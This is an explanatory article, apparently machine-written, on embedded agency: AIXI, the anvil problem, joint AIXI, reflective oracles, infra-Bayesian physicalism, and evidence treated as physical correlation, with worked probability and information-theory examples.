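# Embedded agency and the physical grounding of inference

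## What it means to be part of the world one models

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they reason about and act on. An agent, loosely, is anything that takes in information and chooses actions based on it, such as a person, a crow or a trading program. Every known agent is embedded. Brains are made of tissue and programs run on chips, and both obey the same physics as the storm or share price the agent is trying to predict. Most of the mathematics of rational belief and choice leaves this out and describes an agent separate from the world, which receives signals through one fixed channel and acts through another.

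Ignoring the fact that an agent is part of the world it models is often harmless, but not when one asks how the agent comes to know anything. A person's belief that it is raining is a physical state of the brain, and the brain has access to the rain only through a chain of physical events (drops, light, retina, nerve) that tends to put the brain in one state when it rains and in another when it doesn't. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists disagree about how much an agent can learn through such a chain, what resources the chain requires, and whether the result counts as knowledge.

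### Alexei and Emmy

The standard presentation of the problem uses two cartoon characters. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) begins with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and Alexei can hold all of it in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, so he has to consider every possible game, but he knows exactly what each sequence of presses would produce in any of them. He never has to think about himself. Nothing in the game can alter him, so he can treat himself as an indivisible, unchanging atom.

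Demski and Garrabrant introduce Emmy in *Embedded Agents*, the web version of the same text, with the words "Emmy is playing real life." She has no screen and no controller. She lacks three things that Alexei has.

Emmy has no known function from actions to outcomes. Alexei compares the inputs he could give the game and picks the best, but Emmy's choice is part of the world she is modelling, and only one of her options will ever happen. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about the money. The usual way to value an option is to ask how probable each result is given that she takes it, which means dividing by the probability that she takes it. If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the ten, the probability of taking the five is zero, and its value is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Real people take the ten without difficulty,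 so there must be some sensible way to reason here, but Demski and Garrabrant list the general problem as open. A world much larger than Emmy might also contain a second Emmy running the same program, which makes the problem harder because it is then unclear whether her decision happens in one place or two.

Emmy is also smaller than the world she models. According to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a later part of the same web series, an agent bigger than its environment can hold an exact model of it, think through the consequences of every course of action, and, if unsure which environment it faces, consider all the candidates at once. Emmy can do none of these in any straightforward way, if only because a complete model of her world would have to include a complete model of her. MIRI adds that she might still have the right theory, with the true laws and starting conditions written down,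 but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. Unlike Alexei, she would then be uncertain about the consequences of her own beliefs.

Emmy is made of the same stuff as the things she reasons about, so she can study and improve herself. She can also damage herself, change her own goals by mistake, or start a process in her own head that works against her. *Embedded Agency*, a short wiki entry by Pace and Noosphere89, puts the point in reductionist terms, saying that agents consist of parts that are not agents, such as bits and atoms.

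Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and exchange only predefined signals with it. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those around it. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these properties as separate, since having parts is what lets an agent improve itself. They derive four research problems from these properties: how to make decisions, how to model a world that contains the agent, how to delegate to a smarter successor, and how to keep the agent's own subsystems from working against each other. Inference belongs mostly to the second problem. Their paper is an informal survey and offers no finished theory of any of the four.

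Embeddedness is a weaker condition than embodiment, though the two terms are easy to confuse. Embodied cognition is the view in the philosophy of mind that a creature's particular body matters to its thought, so that a creature with hands thinks differently from one with fins. A chess program with no camera or arm has no body in that sense, but it is as embedded as Emmy because it occupies memory on a physical machine. A power cut stops it, a hardware fault can flip one of its bits, and an engineer can edit it.

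### Agents, percepts and boundaries

Formal models of agents run in steps. In each step, the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back a percept. In Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a percept consists of an observation and a reward, which is a number the agent tries to accumulate. Some models drop the reward. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that takes a history and gives probabilities for the next action, and an environment as a rule that takes a history and gives probabilities for the next observation. It also points out that these definitions are symmetric, so swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent.

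These definitions suit Alexei well because they don't mention matter, size or place. To apply them to Emmy, someone has to say which part of the world she is. The agent-environment boundary separates the states that count as the agent from all the others, and there is usually more than one reasonable place to draw it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick. The stick works like part of the hand when the person is feeling their way with it, but it is an object like any other when they are looking at it. One can likewise draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around the last few layers only, and the paper cites a result that the program's best policy can change with the choice.

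*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses Conway's Game of Life as an example of a world that can contain an agent. The game is played on an infinite grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite patch of cells that carries out a computation. Its boundary is the ring of cells around the patch, since the patch and this ring are all one needs to work out what the patch does next (predicting two steps ahead requires a thicker ring). Lewandowski and colleagues prove that when the agent reads exactly the cells in this boundary, the patch amounts to an agent of the ordinary kind, which receives observations and sends out actions while most of its environment stays hidden. So the language of percepts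 and actions can apply to Emmy as well as to Alexei, at least as a description of one region of a world made only of cells.

### Priors and Bayes' rule

An agent that learns needs some opinion to start from. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before taking a piece of evidence into account. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

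P(h) is the prior. P(e | h), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(e) is how probable the evidence was overall. It is often easier to work with odds, because multiplying the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods gives the updated odds without requiring P(e).

Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. Game theorists say that a prior has a grain of truth if it gives the real world positive probability. Alexei's prior has one by construction, since he keeps every possible game in mind. Emmy has no room for even one fully detailed hypothesis about her world, so she can't simply assume that her prior has a grain of truth.

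### The 90% gauge

How much can one piece of matter reveal about another? Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup. Next to it is a device, which we will call the 90% gauge, that shows either "heads" or "tails" and matches the coin nine times in ten, whichever way the coin lies.

Entropy measures how uncertain something is. For a variable that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is the sum of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x)), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. Now the gauge shows heads. The coin is heads with probability 0.9 and tails with probability 0.1, and the entropy that remains is

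0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

A reading of tails also leaves 0.469 bits of entropy. Mutual information is the entropy before the reading minus the average entropy after it, so the gauge carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the coin.

The device is right 90% of the time but provides less than 0.9 bits, because its user doesn't know which readings are wrong. Claude Shannon dealt with this problem in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, using the example of a line that sends 1,000 binary symbols a second, 1% of which arrive wrong. He subtracts the uncertainty that remains after reception, which is 81 bits a second, and gets a rate of 919 bits a second. Subtracting only the errors would give 990. If the line were so noisy that its output was unrelated to its input, half the symbols would still be correct by chance, and counting them would give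 a rate of 500 bits a second even though the line transmitted no information.

A gauge that is wrong nine times in ten also carries 0.531 bits, because anyone who knows about the fault can reverse its readings. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables are related, not whether one reports the other correctly.

A reading of heads is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as probable if the coin is heads as if it is tails. For a fair coin, one such reading moves the odds of heads from even to 9 to 1. The resulting odds also depend on the prior. If the coin came from a bag in which nine coins in ten lie tails up, the same reading only brings the odds to even.

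If the gauge's errors are independent, two readings of heads make the odds 81 to 1 in favor of heads. If the two readings disagree, which happens 18% of the time, the odds return to even. On average the two readings together carry about 0.742 bits, so the second adds only 0.211 to the first one's 0.531. The second must add less than the first because there was only one bit to find out. The same arithmetic applies to the faulty disk drive at the start of MacKay's textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. The drive flips a tenth of the bits it stores. Storing each bit three times and taking a majority vote reduces the error rate to about 3%, and storing about sixty copies reduces it to one in 10¹⁵, which is roughly what MacKay thinks a usable drive needs.

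The coin and gauge also give a first example of how the embedded view can change a model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden coin with a noisy readout and an agent that can either toss the coin again or leave it and take another reading. Predicting the readings for every possible sequence of actions requires infinitely many states, because an agent that never re-tosses could reach odds of 9 to 1, 81 to 1, 729 to 1 and so on without limit. But the agent in the example follows a simple routine, re-tossing after one or two further readings. Under this routine, the agent and coin together pass through finitely many situations, and a finite model predicts them perfectly. The paper credits embedded agency with the idea of modelling the two jointly. The finite model describes the pair, however, and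 whether the agent could contain such a model is a further question.

### Five positions and three disputes

People can accept all these definitions and still disagree about what they imply for reasoning. One position keeps the outside view, holding that a model of an agent as separate from its world is inaccurate but still the best ideal available. Its main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner, which Wyeth and Hutter call a "Cartesian dualist".

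Others start from the gauge and hold that evidence is physical correlation. On this view, a mind gets accurate beliefs about a thing only by interacting with it, directly or through a chain of other things. Some philosophers and alignment researchers object that correlation arises too easily to be enough for knowledge. The gauge carries 0.531 bits about the coin, but few people would say that it knows anything.

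Another view is that physics supplies only states and changes of state. Whether those changes count as inference then depends partly on an observer, who decides which beliefs to assign to which states.

Some researchers consider it an advantage for an agent to be part of the world it models. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an agent which predicts its own actions as well as its percepts can treat its own behaviour as evidence about similar agents.

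Three questions divide these camps further. How much energy does it take to correlate one piece of matter with another, and what is the correlation worth to the agent that has it? What must stay unknown to an agent just because it is inside the world, no matter how intelligent it is or how long it observes? And can a physical reasoner have good grounds to trust its own methods when every check it runs on them is another physical process inside it?

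## Modelling the agent as if it stood outside the world

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter published in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that considers every program that could be generating its percepts and acts to maximize its expected reward. It is uncomputable, so nobody can run it, as its defenders acknowledge. They value it because it defines exactly what an ideal learner would do in an unfamiliar world, which gives real systems something to approximate. Demski and Garrabrant, who contrast AIXI with embedded agents, also write that it makes them feel they really understand how an agent like Alexei, who stands outside his world, works. They want an equally clear account of Emmy, their embedded agent, but don't have one.

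### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and print percepts. Each program therefore describes a complete environment, one of the games Alexei might be playing. Before any evidence arrives, a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the probability of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program comes up on average once in 1,024 tries, and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. This weighting is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, and it favours simple explanations. A program can also use further coin tosses as a source of randomness, so the mixture includes environments that involve chance.

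At each step, AIXI drops the programs that contradict the history so far. The weights of the rest, rescaled to add up to one, give the probability of each possible next percept after each possible action. AIXI then plans as far as some final step m. It works backwards, finding the best action at step m for every history that could lead there, then the best action at step m − 1 given those choices, and so on until it reaches the present. The action at step k is

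a_k = arg max over a_k of Σ over (o_k, r_k) … max over a_m of Σ over (o_m, r_m) of [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum runs over every program q that would print the observations o and rewards r in response to the actions a. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and pick the best of what the agent might do.

Suppose two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter has four times the weight of the longer, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The left button gives 1 point under both programs. The right button gives nothing under the shorter program and 4 points under the longer one. With one step to go, AIXI presses left, because 1 is more than 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. With two steps to go, it presses right. It expects only 0.8 points from that press, but the result shows which program is running, so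 it can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 from the next one. The total of 2.4 is more than the 2 points it would get from pressing left twice. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because its calculation of expected reward already includes the value of what it would learn.

### What the separation makes provable

Actions enter AIXI's formula only as inputs. None of the programs predicts them, so AIXI can work out what a program would print after any button press, including one it will never make. AIXI never assigns a probability to its own choice, so Emmy's problem of dividing zero by zero can't arise.

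The same set-up gives a strong guarantee about prediction. Suppose some 1,000-bit program predicts the percepts well. AIXI's mixture contains that program, so it always gives the actual percepts at least 2^(−1000) times the probability that the program does. If a predictor's loss is the base-2 log of one over the probability it gave to what happened, AIXI's total loss can exceed the program's by at most 1,000 bits, however long AIXI runs. Demski and Garrabrant stress that this holds even if no program describes the real world exactly. In their view, AIXI assumes that every rival predictor is computable, which is a weaker assumption than that the world is computable.

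The guarantees about action are much weaker. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the rewards that follow from its own actions, but generally not those of actions it doesn't take. An agent that wrongly expects the best action to be harmful may never try it, and so never discover the mistake. The same paper cites a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI doesn't learn to act optimally in every computable environment. It adds that AIXI's performance depends on the programming language used to measure program length, so without further assumptions nobody can guarantee success even in simple classes of problems. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI does earn the highest expected reward if the environment is a random draw from the universal prior, but this is nearly true by definition. Separating the agent from the world therefore gives a precise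 definition of ideal behaviour and a good theory of prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent does well, even in the kind of world it was designed for.

### The anvil

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the standard objection its usual form when he claimed that AIXI and AIXItl, a variant with limits on computing time and program length, would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". *Anvil Problem*, a wiki entry that quotes him, traces the fault to the way AIXI plans. The formula takes a maximum at every future step up to m, which assumes that something will still be there to calculate it. A real machine's hardware may break or change before then, and no program in AIXI's mixture represents a future in which AIXI's choices stop being the ones the formula picks.

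AIXI can represent its own death to some extent. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities AIXI gives to possible next percepts can add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. It proves that, for an agent that maximises reward, death is equivalent to a permanent state with a reward of zero. But as AIXI survives, its estimate of the danger along the path it has taken tends to zero, whatever the true danger is, though it may still expect death from actions it has avoided.

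AIXI could come to believe that an anvil would end its percepts. An anvil that damages the hardware without destroying it is harder for AIXI to account for. The machine would go on receiving percepts but choose its actions badly, and AIXI would value that future as if it would still choose perfectly.

*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue, discusses Hutter's suggestion that a human could teach AIXI to leave anvils alone by watching it and lowering its reward as it starts to lift one. This could work for dangers that the human recognises in time, but punishment can't teach AIXI anything after the anvil has landed on it. The reply in the dialogue is that AIXI would remain confident that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories, so the training would change its behaviour without correcting the belief behind it.

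*Anvil Problem* also mentions a possible repair, which changes how AIXI handles past actions it wouldn't have chosen. AIXI normally takes the record of its past actions as given. It could instead work out what it would have done at each step, and treat any difference from what its body did as caused by the environment. If engineers harmlessly interfered with its hardware a few times, it could then learn that the physical world sometimes overrides its choices, and that an anvil would probably do so permanently. Yudkowsky's argument shows that AIXI has no built-in reason to protect its hardware, but doesn't prove that it would destroy itself.

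### One distribution for actions and percepts

The obvious way to embed AIXI is to let its hypotheses predict its actions as well as its percepts. Researchers usually assumed this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove it. Their "joint AIXI" applies the universal distribution to the whole history of alternating actions and percepts, so each hypothesis is a program that outputs both. To predict the next percept, joint AIXI divides the probability of the history followed by the new action and that percept by the probability of the history followed by the new action alone.

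This makes the agent's own action evidence, because programs that predicted the action gain weight. If most programs that predict a press of the left button also predict a reward, then pressing left raises the expected reward, even if the button isn't connected to anything. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. Ordinary AIXI is the special case that assumes one program produces the actions and a second, independent program produces the percepts.

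Joint AIXI also has a grain of truth problem, because none of the programs in its mixture generates the true history. Choosing its actions takes a harder computation than any of those programs can carry out. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about what the actions would look like, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

One test of joint AIXI uses one of the simplest possible worlds, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the percept is a copy of its choice. Ordinary AIXI finds this world easy to predict because its mixture includes the copying program. If that program is 20 bits long, the probability AIXI gives to the entire sequence of true percepts never falls below about one in a million, however long the sequence. The probability can stay above that value only if AIXI's later predictions become nearly certain. For joint AIXI, however,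 the probability of the true percepts goes to zero on at least one infinite sequence of actions.

The proof rests on a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence. They showed that the universal distribution can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before it, which a person would spot in a few rounds, if the other bits follow a suitably contrived, uncomputable pattern. The probability of the correct copy keeps falling below 1 by at least some fixed amount. If it fell to 0.9 each time, a hundred such falls would reduce the probability of the whole run to at most 0.00003.

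Solomonoff's normalisation, a small change to the mathematics, removes this failure. The universal distribution leaves some probability unassigned because some programs stop printing. Normalisation divides the missing probability among the possible symbols in proportion to what they already have. If the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.1, leaving 0.3 unassigned, the normalised values are about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction the predictions converge to the true percepts in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are.

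Normalising only rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1, so if it makes the right answer nearly certain, the wrong answer must already have had almost no probability. Together, the two results therefore imply that in the copying world, joint AIXI's lost probability continues to go to the history stopping, rather than to the percept differing from the action. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* interprets this lost probability as an expectation of death. For ordinary AIXI, it shrinks to zero along the path the agent takes.

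Wyeth and Hutter doubt that their positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open. They also describe a promising alternative that turns each joint hypothesis into an environment and then mixes these environments, so that only success at predicting percepts changes the weights. This mixture assigns every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns it, and the same is true of joint AIXI.

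The biggest gap is in the negative result, which relies on actions picked by an adversary. A working joint AIXI would pick its own actions in pursuit of reward and might never produce such a sequence. Nobody has shown whether it fails or succeeds on the actions it would take. Wyeth and Hutter have shown that the usual proof of AIXI's predictive success doesn't carry over to joint AIXI, which gives some support to the suspicion that it fails but doesn't confirm it.

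### Agents that can model their equals

Joint AIXI's trouble comes from an agent that is more powerful than anything it can model. Game theorists met the same difficulty before AIXI existed. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever while learning each other's strategies. They proved that if each player's prior gives some probability to the others' actual strategies, and each responds optimally to its beliefs, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, to the point where no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies. The difficulty of finding a set of strategies for which this condition can hold is called the grain-of-truth problem, and it arises because the optimal response to beliefs about the set must also belong to the set.

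*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about such opponents is another strategy of the same type, so the players have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is modelling, and two agents modelling each other can't both meet that requirement.

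Two agents can't predict each other by simulation, because if each runs the other's program, neither ever finishes. A reflective oracle avoids this problem. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program T outputs 1 on input x greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if that probability is above p, and no if T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. It may answer at random if the probability equals p exactly, and it also has some freedom when T might run forever without an answer.

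Letting the oracle answer at random prevents a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. It would output 0 if the oracle said yes and 1 if the oracle said no, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

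Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, and Leike and colleagues later showed how to approximate one. Their algorithm lists all possible questions and, at stage k, looks for answers to the first k of them. It tries only probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−k), runs each program for k steps and throws out any set of answers that contradicts what the programs did. Each stage refines the answers from the one before, and they converge on a true reflective oracle, although nobody can tell at any stage how close they are. The oracle's random answers also remove enough information that nobody can use it to find out whether an arbitrary program ever stops, a problem no computer can solve in general.

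With a reflective oracle, programs can compute a set of strategies large enough to solve the grain of truth problem. The set contains every ordinary computable strategy and also the optimal strategy for a broad range of priors over the set. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that an agent with such a prior keeps a grain of truth even when its environment contains other agents as powerful as itself. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, and a variant they developed, for embedded Bayesian agents that also predict their own actions.

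A grain of truth isn't enough for good behaviour. If a wrong move can do permanent harm, an optimal Bayesian agent may avoid an action forever because of a mistaken prior, as AIXI may with the right button. Leike and colleagues get a better result from Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. The randomness makes the agent explore. If all the players use Thompson sampling, they approach a Nash equilibrium even if they didn't know the game at the start.

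Leike and colleagues concentrated on Thompson sampling, so they left Kalai and Lehrer's original problem without a fully correct statement or proof. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, supply both in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They prove that ordinary Bayesian players with beliefs over this set of strategies approach equilibrium in known repeated games. They also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

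Wyeth and Hutter think that the version of AIXI built on reflective oracles is an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. It resolves the problems they found with joint AIXI and is easier to approximate than AIXI itself. Their main reservation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, which makes it unclear what the agent would do about improving itself. Demski and Garrabrant add that such an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, unlike Emmy, their example of an embedded agent. Reflective oracles let an agent believe in other agents like itself, but they don't solve the anvil problem, because a strategy is a fixed rule from histories to actions and no event in a game can rewrite it.

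### Putting the agent into the physics

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with space-time embedded intelligence. Wyeth and Hutter describe a series of models in which the agent is increasingly part of the universe's own computation. In the most extreme one, the universe is a machine working on a tape, and the agent is some of the bits on it. The universe can erase or change those bits like any others, so an anvil destroying the agent is no harder to describe than any other event. But Wyeth and Hutter aren't convinced that this is a useful theory of intelligence, since it captures the problems of embeddedness by assuming almost nothing. Demski and Garrabrant object that the approach measures an agent's intelligence by imagining a super-intelligent designer who looks at the universe from outside and chooses which agent to put there, which their embedded agent, Emmy, can't do.

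In 2021 Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, tried to construct hypotheses that don't place the agent outside the world. They call dualistic agents "cartesian". Physics gives no observer a special place, so its laws alone don't predict what a particular agent will see. A cartesian agent has to add "bridge rules", which specify where it is in the universe and how physical quantities determine its observations, such as the pixels of its camera. These rules lengthen the program that encodes the true hypothesis, and so lower the hypothesis's prior probability.

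Kosoy and Appel argue that the extra length can hold back practical algorithms much more than an agent like AIXI, which needs only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes to catch up with a thousand-bit rival. For example, a password of n digits takes only a few bits per digit to write down, but an agent that has to guess it may need 10ⁿ attempts.

They also argue that bridge rules distort what the agent believes. "All the pixels went black" is a short description from the agent's point of view, so a hypothesis that the world behaves differently after that event is only slightly longer than one without the change. The agent should therefore be quite unsure whether throwing a towel over its camera will change the laws of physics. But in physical terms, a towel on a camera is a complicated arrangement of matter, and a law that made an exception for it would be very long. A cartesian agent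 also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour a theory like evolution for explaining why the agent exists.

A hypothesis in the infra-Bayesian system is a joint belief about the outputs of a large set of programs and the state of the physical universe. Different hypotheses may describe physical states in different terms, such as atoms or quantum fields. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent uses sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, before it has computed a program's output, it can leave the probabilities of the possible answers entirely open. The agent judges a policy by its worst case over the set.

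The central mathematical tool, the bridge transform, works out which programs the physical universe is running. If a program outputs either 0 or 1, and each physical outcome has the same probability whichever it outputs, then nothing in the universe depends on the program and there is no reason to say that it is running. If instead a lamp matches the program's output nine times in ten, the lamp is on with probability 0.9 when the output is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0, and off with the reverse probabilities. The two distributions therefore overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the transform allows a probability of at most 0.2 that the universe isn't running the program. The transform never establishes that a program is definitely not running, because a more detailed look at the physics might reveal that it is.

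The agent locates itself in the universe in the same way. Its own source code is one of the programs, and the agent exists wherever the physical state depends on what that code outputs for a given history. A hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or many, and needs no bridge rule to locate them. The anvil's effect is now simple to describe too, because after it lands, the physical state no longer depends on what the code would output for later histories.

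But the theory strangely restricts what an agent can want. Kosoy and Appel find that the agent can never prefer that fewer programs run, because the bridge transform can't rule out that a program is running. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. Yet many people can imagine lives worse than death. Kosoy and Appel consider several responses, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists, that the formalism is wrong somewhere, and that we should accept the result. In a note on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year later, the author still called this the strongest objection, but considered the theory the best guess about how an agent could learn about a world that contains it.

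The theory agrees with the ordinary cartesian calculation when agent and environment are separate, provided that programs outside the agent don't depend on what the agent does. However, Kosoy and Appel had proved their results only for finite sets of states and programs, and had no theorem showing that their agent learns faster than a cartesian one. Faster learning was one of the main reasons for getting rid of bridge rules, but it is still supported only by a plausibility argument.

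### Deriving the boundary

Lewandowski and colleagues give the outside view some support, even though their theorem starts from a world with no separation between agent and environment. The theorem is about patches of cells, such as those in the Game of Life. It assumes that the world can simulate any computation and that its local rule is the same everywhere.

If the patch, called an automaton, reads exactly the cells in its boundary, it is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process. This is the standard model of an environment that an agent sees only in part. Once someone has chosen a patch, the agent-environment boundary follows from the world's dynamics and doesn't have to be postulated.

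This justifies dualism as a way of describing an agent, but not as an account of what an agent is like. Under the theorem's condition, anything that can change the automaton's internal state must arrive through its inputs. So if a stray pattern crashes into the patch and wrecks it, the pattern is an observation and the wreckage is the automaton's next internal state. AIXI, by contrast, can't receive an observation that changes how it calculates. The theorem also gives its exact description to someone who can see the whole grid, which the automaton can't do.

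The automaton is also small, and this is where it differs most from AIXI. It can hold no more than its internal states allow. Ten black-and-white cells have 1,024 possible states, so with an unchanging input the patch must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps, and it can't produce a pattern with a longer cycle. The world around it has room for any computation at all. Making the agent bigger raises the limit but never removes it, since every agent is a finite part of an unbounded world. The automaton also has some minimum size, and the world may need several steps to simulate one step of it, so it generally can't observe its surroundings in full detail or at full speed. (David Wolpert has proved limits on inside reasoners that don't depend on their size.)

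What should such an agent aim for, if it can never learn everything? Lewandowski and colleagues propose a quantity they call interactivity. It uses algorithmic complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, and applies it to the agent's behaviour, meaning its record of inputs and outputs:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

An agent that does the same thing forever scores close to zero, because a short program can describe its future even without its past. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but predictable from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's highest possible score lies between a fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, give or take a constant. More capacity therefore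 allows more interactivity. They also claim that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, but they call this claim speculative and philosophical.

Algorithmic complexity is uncomputable in general, so the experiment uses prediction error instead. An agent generates a stream of actions, and a predictor tries to forecast them. The score is the error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus the error of a copy that keeps learning. To score well, the agent must behave in ways that the predictor can't yet foresee but can quickly learn. Under this version of the score, an agent that stops learning provably does worse than it could. Half of this result is true by definition, because if the predictor stops learning, the two errors are the same and the score is zero.

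The experiment had no outside environment, so the agent saw only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of deep network for choosing actions. One was purely linear and could compute only linear functions, however many layers it had. The other used ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and let a network represent far more complicated functions. The linear network sustained its interactivity and produced a slowly changing wave, which a linear predictor could follow as long as it kept learning. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, while making it deeper helped a lot but also made its behaviour more erratic.

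The simpler network may have done better for reasons largely unrelated to being embedded. The networks had at most four layers, but training through ten predicted steps at a time made them behave like networks of forty layers. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that such training can be unstable and that this may explain part of the difference. The predictor was also linear, which could have favoured a linear network. Because there was no environment to learn about, the experiment tested whether a network can keep changing in a learnable way, not whether an agent that seeks interactivity would learn more about the world around it.

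## Evidence as physical correlation

A dualistic agent such as AIXI is defined as receiving percepts, so no explanation is required of why they are evidence about the world. An embedded agent's percepts do need that explanation, because they are physical events inside the agent. One answer is that an event is evidence about something when causes have correlated the two, and that mutual information measures how strong the correlation is.

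### From sunlight to belief

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What is Evidence?* illustrates this view with an untied shoelace. Sunlight bounces off the lace, and some of it enters the wearer's eyes. The retina turns the light into nerve impulses, the visual areas of the brain use these to build a three-dimensional model, and the wearer recognises that the lace is untied. The steps are all ordinary physical events, and together they leave the brain in a state that matches the state of the shoe.

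Yudkowsky defines evidence as an event "entangled" through cause and effect with the thing one is asking about. He uses "entangled" in a non-quantum sense, to mean only that the causes connecting two things have left them in correlated states.

Some causal influences don't produce evidence. Light from the shoelaces also falls on rocks, but a rock ends up in much the same state whether the laces are tied or untied. Photographic film does change, so a photograph can be evidence in court. For Yudkowsky, an event is evidence about something only if it would happen differently depending on that thing's state. If the laces had been tied, different light would have reached the person's eye, and they would have believed something else. Someone who would have believed the laces were untied whatever they saw could be right only by luck.

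Yudkowsky also states the condition technically, as a requirement for mutual information between the event and its target, relative to the person's current uncertainty about both. This is stricter than requiring a causal link, as a reader's comment under the essay shows. Two cards from a shuffled deck lie face down. Somebody who has looked at both will build a monument on the Moon if and only if the cards are the same colour. The right-hand card therefore helps to determine whether the monument gets built. But finding that it is red leaves the probability of a monument at 25/51, because 25 of the other 51 cards are red, and the same is true if it is black. The right-hand card alone carries no information about the monument, although the two cards together determine whether it gets built.

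### A gauge stuck on heads

A jammed gauge that always shows "heads" is right half the time with a fair coin, but its reading doesn't change the odds that the coin is heads. The probability that it shows heads is 1 whichever way the coin landed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for the working 90% gauge. Yudkowsky's equivalent is a machine that beeps whether someone enters winning or losing lottery numbers.

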